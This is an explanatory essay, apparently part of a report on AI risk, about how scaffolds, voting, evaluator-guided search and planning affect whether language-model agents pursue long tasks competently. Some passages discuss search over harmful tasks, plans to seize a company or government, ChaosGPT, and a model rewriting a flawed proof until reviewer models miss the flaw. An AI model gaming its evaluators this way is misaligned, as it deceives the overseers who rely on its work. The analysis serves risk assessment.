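| Environment | A shell command fails, but the agent misses the error and carries on as if it had worked. |
| Instruction | The user excludes some files from a change of permissions, and the agent changes them all. |
| False assumption | The agent takes it for granted that every database table has a `created_at` column. |
| Planning | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data. |
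| Forgetting | The agent filters for new products but later puts a refurbished one in the basket, although the rule is still in its prompt. |
| Accumulated error | An early table includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it. |
| Memory limit | Earlier figures drop out of the prompt because the history has grown too long. |

Forgetting, accumulated error and memory limits occur mainly in long tasks. The other four types of failure also occur in short tasks, but often get worse as tasks get longer. A language model assigned the categories. On a sample of 40 failed runs, its labels agreed well with one human annotator's, and more closely than two human annotators' labels agreed with each other. Environment, instruction, planning and accumulated errors made up 72.5% of the failures. The exact split deserves little weight, because one run can fail in several ways at once and an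 early planning error may cause the later ones.

If the error rate is constant, success follows p^n, which in percentage points falls fastest over the first few steps and then levels off. When Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks by adding subtasks, success usually held up or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply, which suggests that the error rate rises as tasks get longer. Robot tasks were an exception, with success falling steeply almost from the start. But one extra subtask can add several actions, and the number varies between domains, so plotting success against subtasks is not a clean test of p^n. In their survey, Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

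Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone probably won't remove the main causes of failure, and that developers need better planning and memory methods. Their evidence for the first claim is weak, because the two models they tested in every domain were GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and neither was its developer's strongest available model. Larger models did do better in the adding task, where only model size changed. The time horizons METR measures have also grown so much that it now calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because its suite has too few tasks that long.

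### The same scaffold with a better model

Compounding errors are a serious objection to premise 3, the claim that the combined system pursues its goal competently. If p, the model's chance of success at each step, is 0.99, a 200-step task succeeds 13% of the time. With the same scaffold, the task succeeds 82% of the time when p is 0.999 and 98% of the time when p is 0.9999. The protection that compounding errors provide therefore shrinks as models become more reliable, even if nobody changes the scaffold.

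Compounding errors are also an awkward safeguard against turning a non-agentic model into an agent. The developers of a system like Scientist AI want its answers to be as accurate as possible, and much of what makes an answer accurate also makes a step in a loop more likely to be right. Self-conditioning may strengthen the safeguard, because a model that has learned only to continue text should be especially likely to continue a record of mistakes. This is an inference, since Sinha and colleagues did not test pure text predictors. Their experiment also showed that a scaffold can reduce the effect by leaving the old answers out of the prompt.

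A low success rate also matters less to someone who can easily try again. At 13% per run, ten independent runs would give a 76% chance of at least one success. But METR's results for GPT-5 show that repeated runs of the same task are far from independent. GPT-5 failed every run on a third of the tasks, and a few more attempts at those tasks would probably have failed as well.

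## Noticing and repairing errors

The formula p^n counts each step as right or wrong, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the system made and then corrected. Suppose the system makes a mistake at each step with probability e, and notices and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes before they do lasting damage. The effective error rate per step is then e(1 − r).

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.9, the effective error rate is 0.001. The half-success length rises from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as cutting the model's error rate to a tenth. At the same e, the agent would need to repair about 96.5% of its mistakes to have an even chance of succeeding at the 2,000-step mailbox job.

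Checking can also introduce errors. If it makes a fraction w of the correct steps wrong, the effective error rate becomes e(1 − r) + (1 − e)w. In the example above, a w of 0.01 brings the rate to 0.0109, slightly worse than no checking. Correct steps far outnumber wrong ones, so a useful check must almost never make a correct one wrong.

### Who supplies the repair

In the leap-year repair, the scaffold only passed on error messages, and the model worked out the corrections. A scaffold can also repeat a failed request, ask for several answers and compare them, run the tests after every edit, or restore a saved copy of the files when an edit makes things worse. None of this requires the scaffold to understand the task. But a retry helps only if the next attempt is likely to be different, and tests catch only the faults that somebody wrote a test for. Restoring the files removes the damage,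 but the model still has to find a better edit.

### Voting on each step

The simplest way to compare answers is to ask the model the same question three times and act on the majority answer. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when at least two answers are:

```
3e²(1 - e) + e³ = 3e² - 2e³
```

For e = 0.01, the formula gives about 0.0003, so the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises to about 2,300 steps, for three times the compute. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree.

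A stricter rule is to keep asking until one answer leads every other by k votes. In the same worst case, the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − e)/e)^k). The table compares the two rules.

| Chance that one answer is wrong | Majority of three is wrong | First answer to lead by three is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000003 | 0.000000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.0014 |
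| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Voting helps when e is below one half and hurts when e is above it, because the more common answer wins. The formulas also assume that the answers are independent and that each step is small enough for two correct answers to match. Because the program acts only after the vote, the action need not be reversible, whereas repairing a mistake after the action usually requires a way to undo it.

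### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the stricter rule in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to get a small model through more than a million steps. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

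MAKER makes fresh calls to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and the program passes the winning answer to the next call. No call includes the full history, so a record of earlier mistakes can't make later ones more likely, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' adding task.

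The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers. About one in 1,000 of its normal-length replies was wrong. At exactly that rate, the model would have less than a one in 10^450 chance of completing the puzzle without voting. Taking the majority answer from three replies would raise the chance to about 4%, and requiring one answer to lead by three votes would raise it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three because they wanted at least a 95% chance of success, and their full run contained no errors.

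The run took at least 3.1 million calls, and the shortest reply in the first round was 256 tokens, so the model probably wrote at least 800 million tokens. A few lines of ordinary code can solve the same puzzle in seconds. Meyerson and colleagues accept this because they wanted to test how reliably a model can carry out a long procedure. They estimate that using GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. Cognizant (2025), the company whose laboratory built MAKER, reports that small models without extended reasoning gave the best reliability per dollar.

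Longer tasks need few extra votes. With e = 0.001, increasing the required lead by one vote allows a task about 1,000 times longer with the same chance of success. But each call has to cover a single step, because two answers that cover many steps will rarely match all the way through. With 99% accuracy per step, asking for 1,000 steps at a time would make the whole task about 23,000 times more expensive.

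Meyerson and colleagues also had to deal with mistakes that were not independent. MAKER discards any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, although a program could often have repaired the format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. When long or badly formatted replies were kept, the first two answers were both wrong on far more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding those replies reduced these double errors.

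Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 for the top disk instead of disk 2. The replies made the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, which split the wrong votes. The right answer won, but separate calls had misread the list in the same way.

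### Moves that a model keeps getting wrong

A shorter puzzle shows what happens when such mistakes are more common. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested Checkers Jumping, in which n red checkers and n blue ones start at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them, and must swap places. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or just 195 for n = 13. As in MAKER, the prompt gave the strategy, each call made one move and wrote out the new position, and the program took votes until one answer led by three. With this method, OpenAI's o4-mini could not reliably solve boards larger than n = 11.

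Most moves almost never went wrong, but once n reached 12, o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. It typically left out one letter when copying a long string of identical red checkers. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the wrong answer 77% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it 98% of the time. One such error ruins the run, because every later call starts from the wrong position.

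LEAD, the remedy that Pushkin and Abbé propose, gives the model a little more context. The program first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies match. If they differ, it prompts the model for eight moves in a row, both from the current position and from the previous one. It discards any of these longer replies that contradict the moves already made, then takes a vote among the rest on the disputed move.

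This works because a move that is hard at the start of a reply can be easier in the middle of one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got the hardest move of a board with n = 15 right half the time when its reply began with that move, and every time when its reply began two moves earlier. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 56% of runs for n = 12 and 76% for n = 13. Each attempt at n = 13 took about seven million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting.

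The program still relies on disagreement between votes to detect a problem, and a model's votes can all agree on a wrong answer. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 at n = 17 that Pushkin and Abbé raised the first round to 70 votes. GPT-5.2 then succeeded in 80% of runs, using about 43 million tokens for a 323-move puzzle.

Some moves in this puzzle were hard partly because of how the test was designed. Most of o4-mini's errors came from writing out the new position, not from choosing the move. In the leap-year example, the computer stored the files, so the model never had to copy out the whole project. A few lines of code that applied each move to the board would probably have prevented most of the errors, but Pushkin and Abbé excluded such tools because they were studying the model's own abilities. They also found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, so combining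 votes from several models might help.

Correlated mistakes are probably not limited to copying, though. Voting also made little difference in the adding task, where Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, could complete only slightly more turns when Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote at each turn. They did not establish why, but answers that depend on the same faulty history are unlikely to be independent.

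### Reviewing an answer without outside feedback

A scaffold can also ask the model to check its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for mistakes, and then answer again. This usually made the answers worse. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two.

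Of the 200 questions, GPT-4 had 191 right at the start and 178 at the end. It must have spoiled at least 13 of those 191 right answers, so w is at least about 7%. GPT-3.5 did much worse on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Many of the wrong options sounded relevant, and the request for a review may have pushed the model towards one of them.

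Accuracy rose when a program with access to the right answers stopped the review as soon as the model was correct. GPT-4 then reached 97.5% on the maths problems, and GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. This makes w zero because the review never continues past a correct answer, but someone who already has the answers has little need for the model. Huang and colleagues also compared voting with a debate between copies of GPT-3.5. With nine replies per question, voting scored 88.2% and debate scored 83.0%.

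The 2023 result is a poor guide to current models, many of which reason at length before they answer and can check their work as they go. But more recent evidence doesn't show that the problem has gone away. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total at every turn of the adding task. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the checks had used up their context window. Qwen3 models with extended reasoning gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

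In one of MAKER's long replies, GPT-4.1 mini noticed a problem but couldn't repair it. It found three legal moves where the strategy said there should be only one. It rechecked the position several times and considered whether it had misunderstood the stacks. But it kept treating disk 2 as free to move, although disk 1 was on top of it, and finally chose an illegal move. A program that checked moves against the rules could have rejected that one at once.

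LEAD is evidence to the contrary, since its longer replies improved the hardest moves without any outside information. None of these studies repeats the 2023 test with the best current models. The word "cannot" in the 2023 paper's title is probably too strong now, but a model's review of its own work is still much less reliable than a test or an error message.

### Errors that the environment reports

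Agents that use tools often get error messages. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 recent models use these messages in an online survival game. Each model ran in Claude Code and controlled a character in one shared world for seven hours. The characters had to find food, make equipment, build shelters and explore dungeons. The game kept running between model calls, and characters could not get back materials they had used.

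Most agents eventually recovered when the game reported a problem. Every agent whose character ran out of food found some. Some agents tried to build on an invalid site, and those that later built found a valid one. All but one of the agents that ran short of materials or lost a fight later completed the item or won another fight.

Some of these recoveries were very inefficient. The game rejected 468 building sites from MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open model from Xiaomi, before it accepted seven of the model's commands to choose a site. Stronger models changed their approach soon after a rejection, while weaker ones often just kept trying. Both count as recovery in the results, although only a change of approach shows that the model understood the error.

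The agents did worse when the game gave no signal. The game's housing guide explains how to build a shelter from 37 pieces and then fit a lock to the door, which takes only two units of wood and one of stone. Five agents built the whole shelter, but only three fitted the lock. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other activities when the piece counter reached 37 out of 37. Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept the agents focused on the pieces, and that they overlooked the lock because nothing tracked it. Similarly, 12 of the 14 agents filled at most two of the five equipment slots, so they entered dungeons without full armour.

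These omissions are weaker evidence than the recoveries. The agents were told only to read the guide and play the character, so an agent might reasonably have decided that a lock was not worth the trouble. The scaffold could also have lost the instruction about the lock when it compacted the history. Lin and colleagues ran the game only once, so the exact counts are unreliable.

The difference between reported errors and omissions is still plausible, and it matters for r. A failed command produces text that makes a correction a likely continuation, but a forgotten step produces no text. A scaffold can supply the missing signal with a checklist, provided somebody knows what to put on it. Mingbird, for example, checks for the promised files before it lets a small model finish.

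### When nobody can list the steps

In both puzzles, the experimenters supplied the strategy and divided the work into moves that a program could compare. MAKER's model never had to plan several steps ahead, so most of the agency was in the prompt and the program. For tasks of this kind, compounding errors are not a serious obstacle to premise 3. Someone who can write out a complete procedure, harmless or not, can get a small model to follow it for a very long time.

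Meyerson and colleagues argue that this design could make AI safer, because small models are less dangerous and each call has only a narrow view of the task. That narrow view would also make it harder for a model to recognise that its step is part of a harmful plan.

Open-ended work rarely comes with such a procedure. Meyerson and colleagues began to address this with a version of MAKER in which some model calls propose ways to split a task into two simpler ones and others vote on the proposals. It solved all the test problems that involved multiplying two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But there are well-known ways to break up a multiplication, and each problem has one correct answer. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems cannot be handled this way.

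An agent asked to move a company's customer records to a new system has to discover which records matter, what format the new system requires and who still uses the old one. If the model wrongly assumes that every table has a `created_at` column, as in one failure that Wang and colleagues describe, three calls with the same prompt may well repeat the mistake. Votes on a plan or an email are also harder to count, because two good versions seldom match word for word. Another model would have to judge whether they mean the same thing, and it would make mistakes too.

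Repair also can't undo every mistake. If a fraction u of mistakes does permanent damage, repair can't bring the effective error rate below e × u. With e = 0.01 and u = 0.05, even perfect repair of all other mistakes gives a half-success length of only about 1,400 steps. A vote or a test before the action can prevent some of the permanent damage, but only if it can detect the mistake.

The 468 rejected building sites did no harm because the game refused each request. But a bank might lock an account after a few wrong passwords, and the assistant in the mailbox example can't take back the contract once the outside lawyer has read it. Coding is a favourable case because a scaffold can restore the files and rerun the tests repeatedly. An agent that negotiates a lease has to get more of its steps right the first time, which depends much more on the model than on the scaffold.

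## Search guided by an evaluator

Voting fails when a model is usually wrong. If the right answer comes up once in a hundred tries, a vote will almost certainly discard it, but with an evaluator that can recognise it, the answer only has to appear once. An evaluator (many sources say "verifier") is a program, model or person that scores the model's candidate outputs. With a good evaluator, a loop can return answers that the model inside it rarely gives.

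The simplest method is best-of-N sampling. The program asks the model the same question N times and keeps the answer with the highest score. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k answers is right is

```
coverage = 1 - (1 - p)^k
```

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/p tries. A model that gives the right answer once in a million times would need about three million tries, and if it never gives the right answer, no number of tries is enough. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute this limit to drawing all the answers from the same probability distribution.

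Tree search scores unfinished answers as well. The program samples several possible first steps from the model, keeps the most promising and samples several continuations of each. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 100,000 times, so best-of-N would need about 300,000 attempts for 95% coverage. If an evaluator can recognise each correct step, 44 tries per step are enough, or 220 in total. This reduction depends on an evaluator that can tell whether a partial answer is correct so far, and many work only on finished answers.

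Evolutionary search starts from complete candidates and asks the model to improve them.

```
pool = [starting program]
repeat many times:
    parents = choose some of the best programs in pool
    child = model(task, parents)
    score = evaluate(child)
    if child is valid:
        add child and score to pool
return the best program in pool
```

This can succeed where best-of-N fails because p depends on the prompt. A model might never write an excellent program from scratch, yet have a 1 in 1,000 chance of slightly improving a decent one. It will probably do so within 3,000 tries, and the improved program goes into later prompts.

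Combining two candidate answers can also help. Xu and colleagues argue mathematically that answers written from start to finish nearly all fall within a narrow range of overall probability, while an answer spliced together from two attempts can fall outside it. Such an answer is unusual but not necessarily good, so the evaluator still has to pick out the few improvements. To give the search more guidance, their system has the model break the problem into smaller goals, each with its own check.

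### What a faulty evaluator accepts

Coverage counts a success as soon as a right answer exists, but the program also has to choose it. Suppose the evaluator accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

```
p / (p + (1 - p) × f)
```

With p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, only 17% of accepted answers are right. Out of 300 tries, the evaluator would accept about three right answers and 15 wrong ones. This share doesn't depend on the number of tries, so trying more often produces more right answers but doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

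| Chance that one answer is right | Share right if f = 5% | Share right if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9% |

An evaluator that works well on easy questions can therefore be nearly useless on the hard ones that need a search. Evolutionary search can make this worse because it builds on whatever scores well. If a wrong answer scores well by exploiting a fault in the evaluator, later candidates will exploit the same fault. The robot that flipped the red Lego brick over exploited a fault of this kind in its reward.

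### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Mathematics has many problems for which f is practically zero. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system for problems that are "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve". One is the cap set problem. In eight dimensions, each point has eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and the aim is to collect as many points as possible with no three on a line. A computer can check a proposed set quickly, but there are too many sets to try them all.

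FunSearch has the model write a program that builds the set. A run goes like this:

1. A person writes the evaluator and a skeleton program. The skeleton adds points in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. The model writes only the function that assigns priorities, which at the start gives every point the same one.
2. The scaffold takes two functions from the pool, favouring short ones with high scores. It labels them version 0 and version 1, worst first, and prompts the model to write the next version.
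3. The evaluator runs the new function and counts the points in the resulting set. It discards functions that crash, take too long or produce an invalid set.
4. Several pools evolve separately. From time to time the scaffold empties the worst half of them and restarts each with a copy of one of the best programs from a surviving pool.

FunSearch used Codey, a model Google had trained on a large amount of code, and did not change its weights during the search. After roughly a million samples, it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare this result with the best human constructions. A single call to Codey would be a poor baseline because it would almost certainly have produced nothing new.

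Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one, and report that the results were not very sensitive to the choice as long as the model had seen enough code. That suggests much of FunSearch's success came from the loop and the evaluator. People also contributed useful knowledge about the problem through the skeleton. On a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of FunSearch's programs and used it to go well beyond what the search had found.

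AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, has the same two main parts. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model mutates some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores the results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists applications of AlphaEvolve including scheduling work in data centres, speeding up matrix multiplication and designing circuits. In each of these, a program can measure the number to be improved.

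Outsiders have built similar loops. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. The comparison is loose because it compares new runs with published figures, but it supports premise 2, that the search program itself is fairly cheap.

The evaluator can take much more work to build. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, explains that a programmer must first supply instructions, starting code and an evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. They discovered many requirements only when early results violated them. The model can use common sense to fill such gaps in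 a task string, but an evaluator enforces only what someone wrote into it.

### The effect of feedback

*Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (De Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) measures how much a model gains from seeing earlier results. Computers solve equations about heat or fluid flow by dividing space into a grid and replacing derivatives with weighted sums of nearby values. A mimetic operator is a set of weights that also preserves exact properties of the original equation, such as conservation. The weights near the edges of the grid are hard to choose because they must meet several requirements at once.

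The models in the study proposed only a structure, such as how many neighbouring values each sum near an edge should use. An ordinary program then calculated the weights or found that none would work, and a separate program tested the result.

| Source of the proposals | Proposals | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Models that saw earlier proposals with full test results | 120 | 55.0% |
| A program using expert knowledge | 240 | 50.0% |
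| Models that saw only the structure of earlier proposals | 120 | 26.7% |
| Models that saw no earlier proposals | 120 | 16.7% |
| Random choice | 240 | 13.3% |

The models did not do significantly better than chance without earlier results, but when given them they did about as well as a program that de Curtò and de Zarzà had given a good deal of expert knowledge. Seeing many results may have helped by showing the models which kinds of structure tend to work. The gain apparently did not come from repairing individual mistakes, because after a failed proposal the evaluator accepted repaired versions (20 of 42) at nearly the same rate as fresh ones (25 of 55).

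The best operator came from models that saw only the structure of earlier proposals, although most of their proposals failed. A search needs only one excellent candidate, so the acceptance rate does not fully measure how well it works. De Curtò and de Zarzà also warn that the conditions did not use matched sets of models, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

### Land's system and the AI co-mathematician

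ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. The pairs serve as an evaluator, since any rule that doesn't fit them is wrong. This evaluator is weak because several rules may fit the pairs and differ only on the new grid.

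*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that collects up to 29 candidate answers for each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models produce some candidates by reading the grids as text, some by viewing them as images, and the rest by writing a program that turns the input grid into the output grid. GPT-5.2 then acts as the evaluator. In three separate calls, it reads all the candidates and their reasoning and picks the two most likely answers.

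In February 2026 the benchmark's organisers announced that Land's system had solved 72.9% of a set of unpublished puzzles, the best verified score at the time. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had scored 52.9%, and the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro 54.2%. Land's system scored 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2 but cost about 20 times as much per puzzle (about $39, compared with $1.90). Some of the gain may also have come from using three different models.

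Land published a breakdown for another set, with 167 test grids. At least one candidate was right for 144 of them (86%), but the system's final guesses were right for only 128 (77%). In 17 cases the judges did not select a correct candidate, and in one they combined several wrong candidates into a correct answer. Even so, the judges solved seven more grids than a majority vote would have. On one puzzle, 12 candidates gave the same wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. The judges identified a detail that the examples left open and used their two guesses to cover both possibilities.

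The judges could also make the same mistakes as the candidates. In one puzzle, the examples showed water flowing downwards, and the new grid added walls that block it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judges dismissed the few that had handled them correctly. Land also found that repeatedly having the models refine their answers made the results worse, because the candidates became too similar. FunSearch keeps separate pools to prevent this.

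The AI co-mathematician, another Google DeepMind system, searches for solutions to research problems. A coordinating model sets up parallel lines of work, in which other models search the literature, run code and attempt proofs (Zheng, von Glehn et al., *AI co-mathematician*, 2026). A report counts as finished only when all the reviewer models have approved it. The developers did not train any model specially for the system.

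In May 2026 they reported that it had solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had scored 19%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, entered the problems itself, so the developers could not adjust the system to them. But the scaffold was not the only difference between the two tests. The system had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on how much text it could generate, whereas Epoch's usual test has such a limit. It could also call Gemini Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer.

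Zheng and colleagues describe two ways model reviewers fail. Sometimes a model that cannot repair a flawed argument keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. This is rare, but to be expected when a faulty evaluator guides the search. At other times the reviewers never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each revision. The system got its best results with a better evaluator, a human expert. The mathematician Marc Lackenby read a proof that a reviewer had rejected, saw how to fill the gap, and settled an open question about finite groups.

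Such leads may not last. Land submitted the ARC-AGI-2 system in December 2025 and reports that newer single models soon narrowed its lead at a fraction of the cost. Land expected the advantage of a fixed system over its best single model to keep shrinking as models improved. Meanwhile, search can give people results that would otherwise have to wait for a better model, so a developer who tests a model with single questions may underestimate what others can do with it.

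### Evaluators made from models

For most tasks, no program can check whether an attempt succeeded, so a scaffold has to use a model as the evaluator. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) show that with a perfect evaluator to choose among its answers, the small model Llama 3.1 8B can match the 70-billion-parameter version on two sets of mathematical problems. Without one, the small model may still produce the right answer, but the scaffold can't identify it. Model judges often accept wrong answers and tend to favour answers in certain positions or with a style like their own.

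Combining evaluators helps filter out wrong answers. If two evaluators each accept 5% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, both will accept the same wrong answer only 0.25% of the time. With p = 0.01, requiring both to accept an answer raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 17% to 80%. In practice, evaluators differ in quality and may make the same mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore built Weaver, which estimates each evaluator's accuracy and weights its scores accordingly, using correct answers for only about 1% of the questions. With Weaver choosing among its answers, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% on a group of reasoning and maths tests. This was about 14.5 percentage points higher than with its first answers, and roughly level with o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length.

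Those tests have short answers, whereas an agent's work may leave changes in many files. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the evaluator use tools to inspect the results, for example by opening a spreadsheet and checking that the totals added up. The evaluator also revised its checking procedure between attempts. They tested this method on AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model in every role. A single attempt succeeded 22.3% of the time. Choosing the best of six attempts with a fixed model evaluator raised this to 31.2%, and the full method, also with six attempts, reached 37.0%.

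A different search method that used the benchmark's real scores as feedback reached 42.6%. The self-made evaluator therefore achieved much of the available gain, but even with the true scores, more than half of the tasks remained unsolved, probably because the model never produced a good attempt to choose. The experiment also let the agent make several attempts and keep one. That wouldn't work in a company's live mailbox, because choosing the best of six emails is no use after the agent has sent them all.

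A model can also be trained on its judgements of its own answers. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, improved from 31.0% to between 40.7% and 44.8%, depending on the method. When trained with the true answers instead of its own judgements, it reached 53.3%. The 12-billion-parameter version scored 52.8% with its own judgements and 53.6% with the true answers, while the one-billion-parameter version hardly improved. A model seems to need some competence at a task before training on its own judgements helps much.

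### Dangerous tasks that can be tested

In these cases a scaffold supplies competence that the model lacks when it answers once. It also adds the step in Karnofsky's tool that a language model lacks, which scores the possible actions and keeps the best. In FunSearch, the model narrows down the candidates, and the evaluator runs them instead of forecasting the outcome. The model can remain a pure text predictor while the combined system optimises hard for a score. These cases are the best evidence for premise 3, but they cover only tasks in which a program can test candidates repeatedly, with little compute and without consequences. FunSearch could use a million samples because a bad priority function did no harm.

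Some harmful work meets the same conditions. A person looking for security flaws in a widely used program can run a copy on their own computer, where a failed attempt uses few resources and alerts nobody. Fraud by mass messaging nearly meets them, because the replies show which messages work and most failures have almost no consequences for the sender. However, each trial reaches a real person who may report it. For tasks like these, a model's poor score on a single attempt is weak evidence of safety.

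Many of the most serious dangers are less suited to this kind of search. An attack on a live computer system may set off an alarm at the first mistake, even if the attacker has practised on a copy. The decisive test of work with dangerous organisms or chemicals requires a laboratory, time, money and skill. The success of a plan to take control of a company or a government depends on how people respond when they notice it, and whoever carries it out can't start again. Search could still improve parts of such a plan, like a piece of software, but there is no quick, easy way to test the whole plan.

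Simulation moves some tasks from the second group to the first. *Materials science in the era of large language models*, a review article, describes Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot while it learns. Eureka trains simulated robots with each formula, then gives the model the best formulas and statistics on how they performed. Its formulas beat those of human experts on a large majority of tasks. A simulated robot can crash without damage, but the search will also favor formulas that score well only because of errors in the simulator, so its results still need testing in the real world. Physics simulators are accurate enough for this to work fairly often, but nobody has a comparable simulator for decisions in a boardroom or a ministry.

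A model that predicts well could partly replace the evaluator. Scientist AI, for example, is a predictor meant to help block an agent's dangerous actions. Someone with unrestricted access to such a predictor could instead ask it which of a thousand plans is most likely to succeed, then carry out that plan without first testing any of them in the real world.

How well this works depends on f, the fraction of bad plans that the predictor wrongly approves. If one plan in 1,000 would succeed and the predictor wrongly approves 1% of the others, only about 9% of the approved plans would work, so someone with only one attempt would probably fail. The errors would also be hard to find beforehand, because nobody can check forecasts about untried plans, and a model that both proposes and judges the plans may overlook the same problem twice. But if the predictor wrongly approved only one bad plan in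 10,000, about 91% of the approved plans would work. Greater accuracy therefore makes the predictor a better safeguard for operators who use it to block actions, and also a better evaluator for anyone who uses it to choose them.

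## Planning ability as a limit on what a scaffold can add

Search works when something outside the model can score the attempts. For most other jobs, the scaffold has to rely on the model's own plan, and the main reply to the scaffold argument is based on this dependence. A programmer can easily add the line "First, write a plan", but that doesn't make the plan good. Memory stores a plan without improving it, and a checklist helps only if somebody already knows the steps. In the million-move puzzle, the experimenters supplied the strategy. According to this reply, without such help the combined system can pursue a goal only as well as the model can plan, so premise 3 fails for any model that plans badly.

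Planning involves at least three abilities. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new system. The agent has to break the goal into workable parts, such as copying the records, checking the copies and closing the old database. It has to foresee consequences, for instance that closing the old database will stop the invoices, because the billing program reads that database at the end of each month. And it has to revise the plan when the new system rejects every record without an email address. A scaffold can prompt for each of these ("List the subtasks", "What could go wrong?", "Does the plan still hold?"), but the model writes the answers.

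*DisasterBench* (2026) compared 14 models and five methods of prompting for a plan, on tasks in which each tool accepts only certain kinds of input. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of method. With a search method called RAP, Gemini got 72% of the plans exactly right, Llama 3.1 8B got 28%, and Ministral 3B got 4%. Small models generally did better with ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting. It raised scores by up to 17 percentage points over plain step-by-step reasoning. Elaborate search reliably helped only models that were already capable, which makes sense if the model's own forecasts have to guide the search.

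### GPT-4 in a loop

Auto-GPT, which Toran Richards published on 30 March 2023, prompted for plans in this way. Each reply from GPT-4 had to contain some reasoning, a short plan and a criticism of that plan, followed by a command. Users soon found that Auto-GPT tended to repeat the same steps without making progress. In April an anonymous user gave it a list of goals that included destroying humanity, and called the result ChaosGPT. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted about them on Twitter, but got no further.

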